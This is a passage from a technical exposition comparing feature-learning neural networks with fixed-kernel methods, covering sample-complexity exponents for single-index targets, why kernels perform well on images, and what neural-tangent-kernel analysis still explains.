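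The overlap takes about s/(ηs^(p−1)) = d^((p−2)/2)/η steps to grow noticeably, where ηs^(p−1) is the movement per step. Gradient noise limits the step size η to about d^(−p/2), so for p above 2, one pass of SGD needs about d^(p−1) examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of this order for ordinary SGD, while earlier results covered a simplified version with very small steps.

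Some of these limits come from the algorithm. For Gaussian inputs, the labels y = x₁³ − 3x₁ are uncorrelated with x₁, but their cubes are correlated with it, since the average of y³x₁ is 324. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that this exponent is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others, and that about d examples suffice for polynomial targets after a suitable transformation.

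A network can get a similar effect without anyone transforming its labels. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that the generative exponent governs SGD that uses each example twice, and that the step size can determine which exponent applies. The table gives the resulting orders for x³ − 3x, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | d = 100 | d = 3,072 |
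|---|---|---|---|
| Any rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| One pass of SGD | d² | 10,000 | 9.4 million |
| One pass of SGD on a smoothed loss | d^(3/2) | 1,000 | 170,000 |
| SGD using each example twice | d | 100 | 3,072 |

The order in the last row is the best possible, because *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) shows that no method can recover the direction from fewer than about d examples.

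SGD's advantage is larger when the target also has a linear part. The information exponent is the lowest degree in the target, which is 1 for x₁ + (x₁³ − 3x₁). SGD can therefore find the direction from about d examples, and it then needs few more to learn the cubic part. A rotation-invariant kernel also learns the linear part from about d examples, but it still needs about d³ for the cubic part because its sample requirement grows with the highest degree in the target.

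Proved guarantees for networks do not always show this advantage. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a sample size of order d^(p/2+2) for a network with one hidden layer, and compares it with dᵏ for kernels, where k is the degree of the target. The network's guarantee is better only when k exceeds p/2 + 2, as it does for a polynomial of degree 5 with a linear part. For x³ − 3x it is worse, at d^3.5 against d³.

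Label noise can also remove part of the advantage. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that some targets with a generative exponent of 2 become computationally hard to learn under strong noise, while others stay learnable.

### Why kernels still do well on images

If a fixed kernel needs billions of examples for a cubic function of an image, it is surprising that kernel regression on CIFAR-10 comes close to trained networks. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this with the distribution of the inputs. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d dimensions, and the inputs have r² times more variance in those dimensions than in the others. The kernel then behaves as if the number of dimensions were

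d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

and it needs about d_eff^ℓ examples for a polynomial of degree ℓ. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, a cubic target takes about a billion examples if the variance is the same in all directions. If r² is 64, then d_eff is 16 and about 4,000 examples are enough.

Natural images roughly fit this description, because most of their variance and most of the information about the label lie in coarse, low-frequency patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. On the original images, networks and kernels had similar accuracy. When they added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, which spreads the variance over more directions, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the networks. Replacing the coarse patterns with noise had the same effect on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

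The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In their simulations the trained network also got worse as d_eff grew, although their theory says that the lowest error a network of a given size can reach does not depend on r. They leave this discrepancy open. They also describe the model as highly stylised, and their kernel theorem does not cover convolutional kernels, which are not rotation-invariant.

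### What fixed-kernel analysis still provides

The case against the kernel regime concerns what it leaves out. Where the approximation holds, it still gives an exact solution for the whole of training, which no theory of feature learning offers at the same generality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, write it for a network that starts at zero and trains by gradient flow on the average squared loss:

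f_t(x) = k(x) · K⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt/n))y.

A wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer provably stays within any chosen distance of the formula for gradient flow with the fixed neural tangent kernel, at all training times and for all inputs in a bounded region. Stopping at time t has much the same effect as a ridge penalty of about 1/t. The network's test error then follows from that of kernel regression, and statisticians know the exact rates at which that error shrinks with more data.

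The formula predicts that the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, each pattern of degree ℓ has an eigenvalue of order d^(−ℓ), so linear patterns take a time of order d, quadratic ones d² and cubic ones d³. Networks that learn features under SGD often follow the same order, because the lowest-degree part of the target dominates the early gradient. But they learn the higher degrees much sooner than the formula predicts once they have found the direction the target depends on.

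Kernel analysis also guides initialisation, because the initial kernel depends on the same signal and gradient sizes that determine whether a deep network can train. Chizat and colleagues point out that initial variances proportional to 1/m are essentially mandatory in very wide networks with more than two layers. Yang and Hu's scaling keeps this variance in the middle layers and changes only the last matrix and the step sizes.

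For networks in the standard or NTK scaling, the fixed kernel is the zeroth-order term of an expansion in 1/m, and Huang and Yau's hierarchy gives the corrections. Yang and Hu note that the hierarchy is consistent with their theorem, because its corrections vanish at a fixed training time as the width grows. Huang and Deng name finite-width and finite-data effects as the main frontier beyond the idealised limits. The expansion is useful only while the corrections are small. In the maximal-update scaling, the hidden signals change by order 1 at every width, so the fixed kernel is not the leading term and the theory has to include feature changes from the start.

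Kernel regression can still serve as the last stage of such a theory. In the cubic example, once the direction is known, only regression on a single number remains, and a fixed kernel does this well. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose treating networks as kernel methods whose features adapt to the data. As a prototype for studying feature learning, they analyse a simplified statistical model in which training can rotate and rescale the features, but they prove no guarantee for actual networks.
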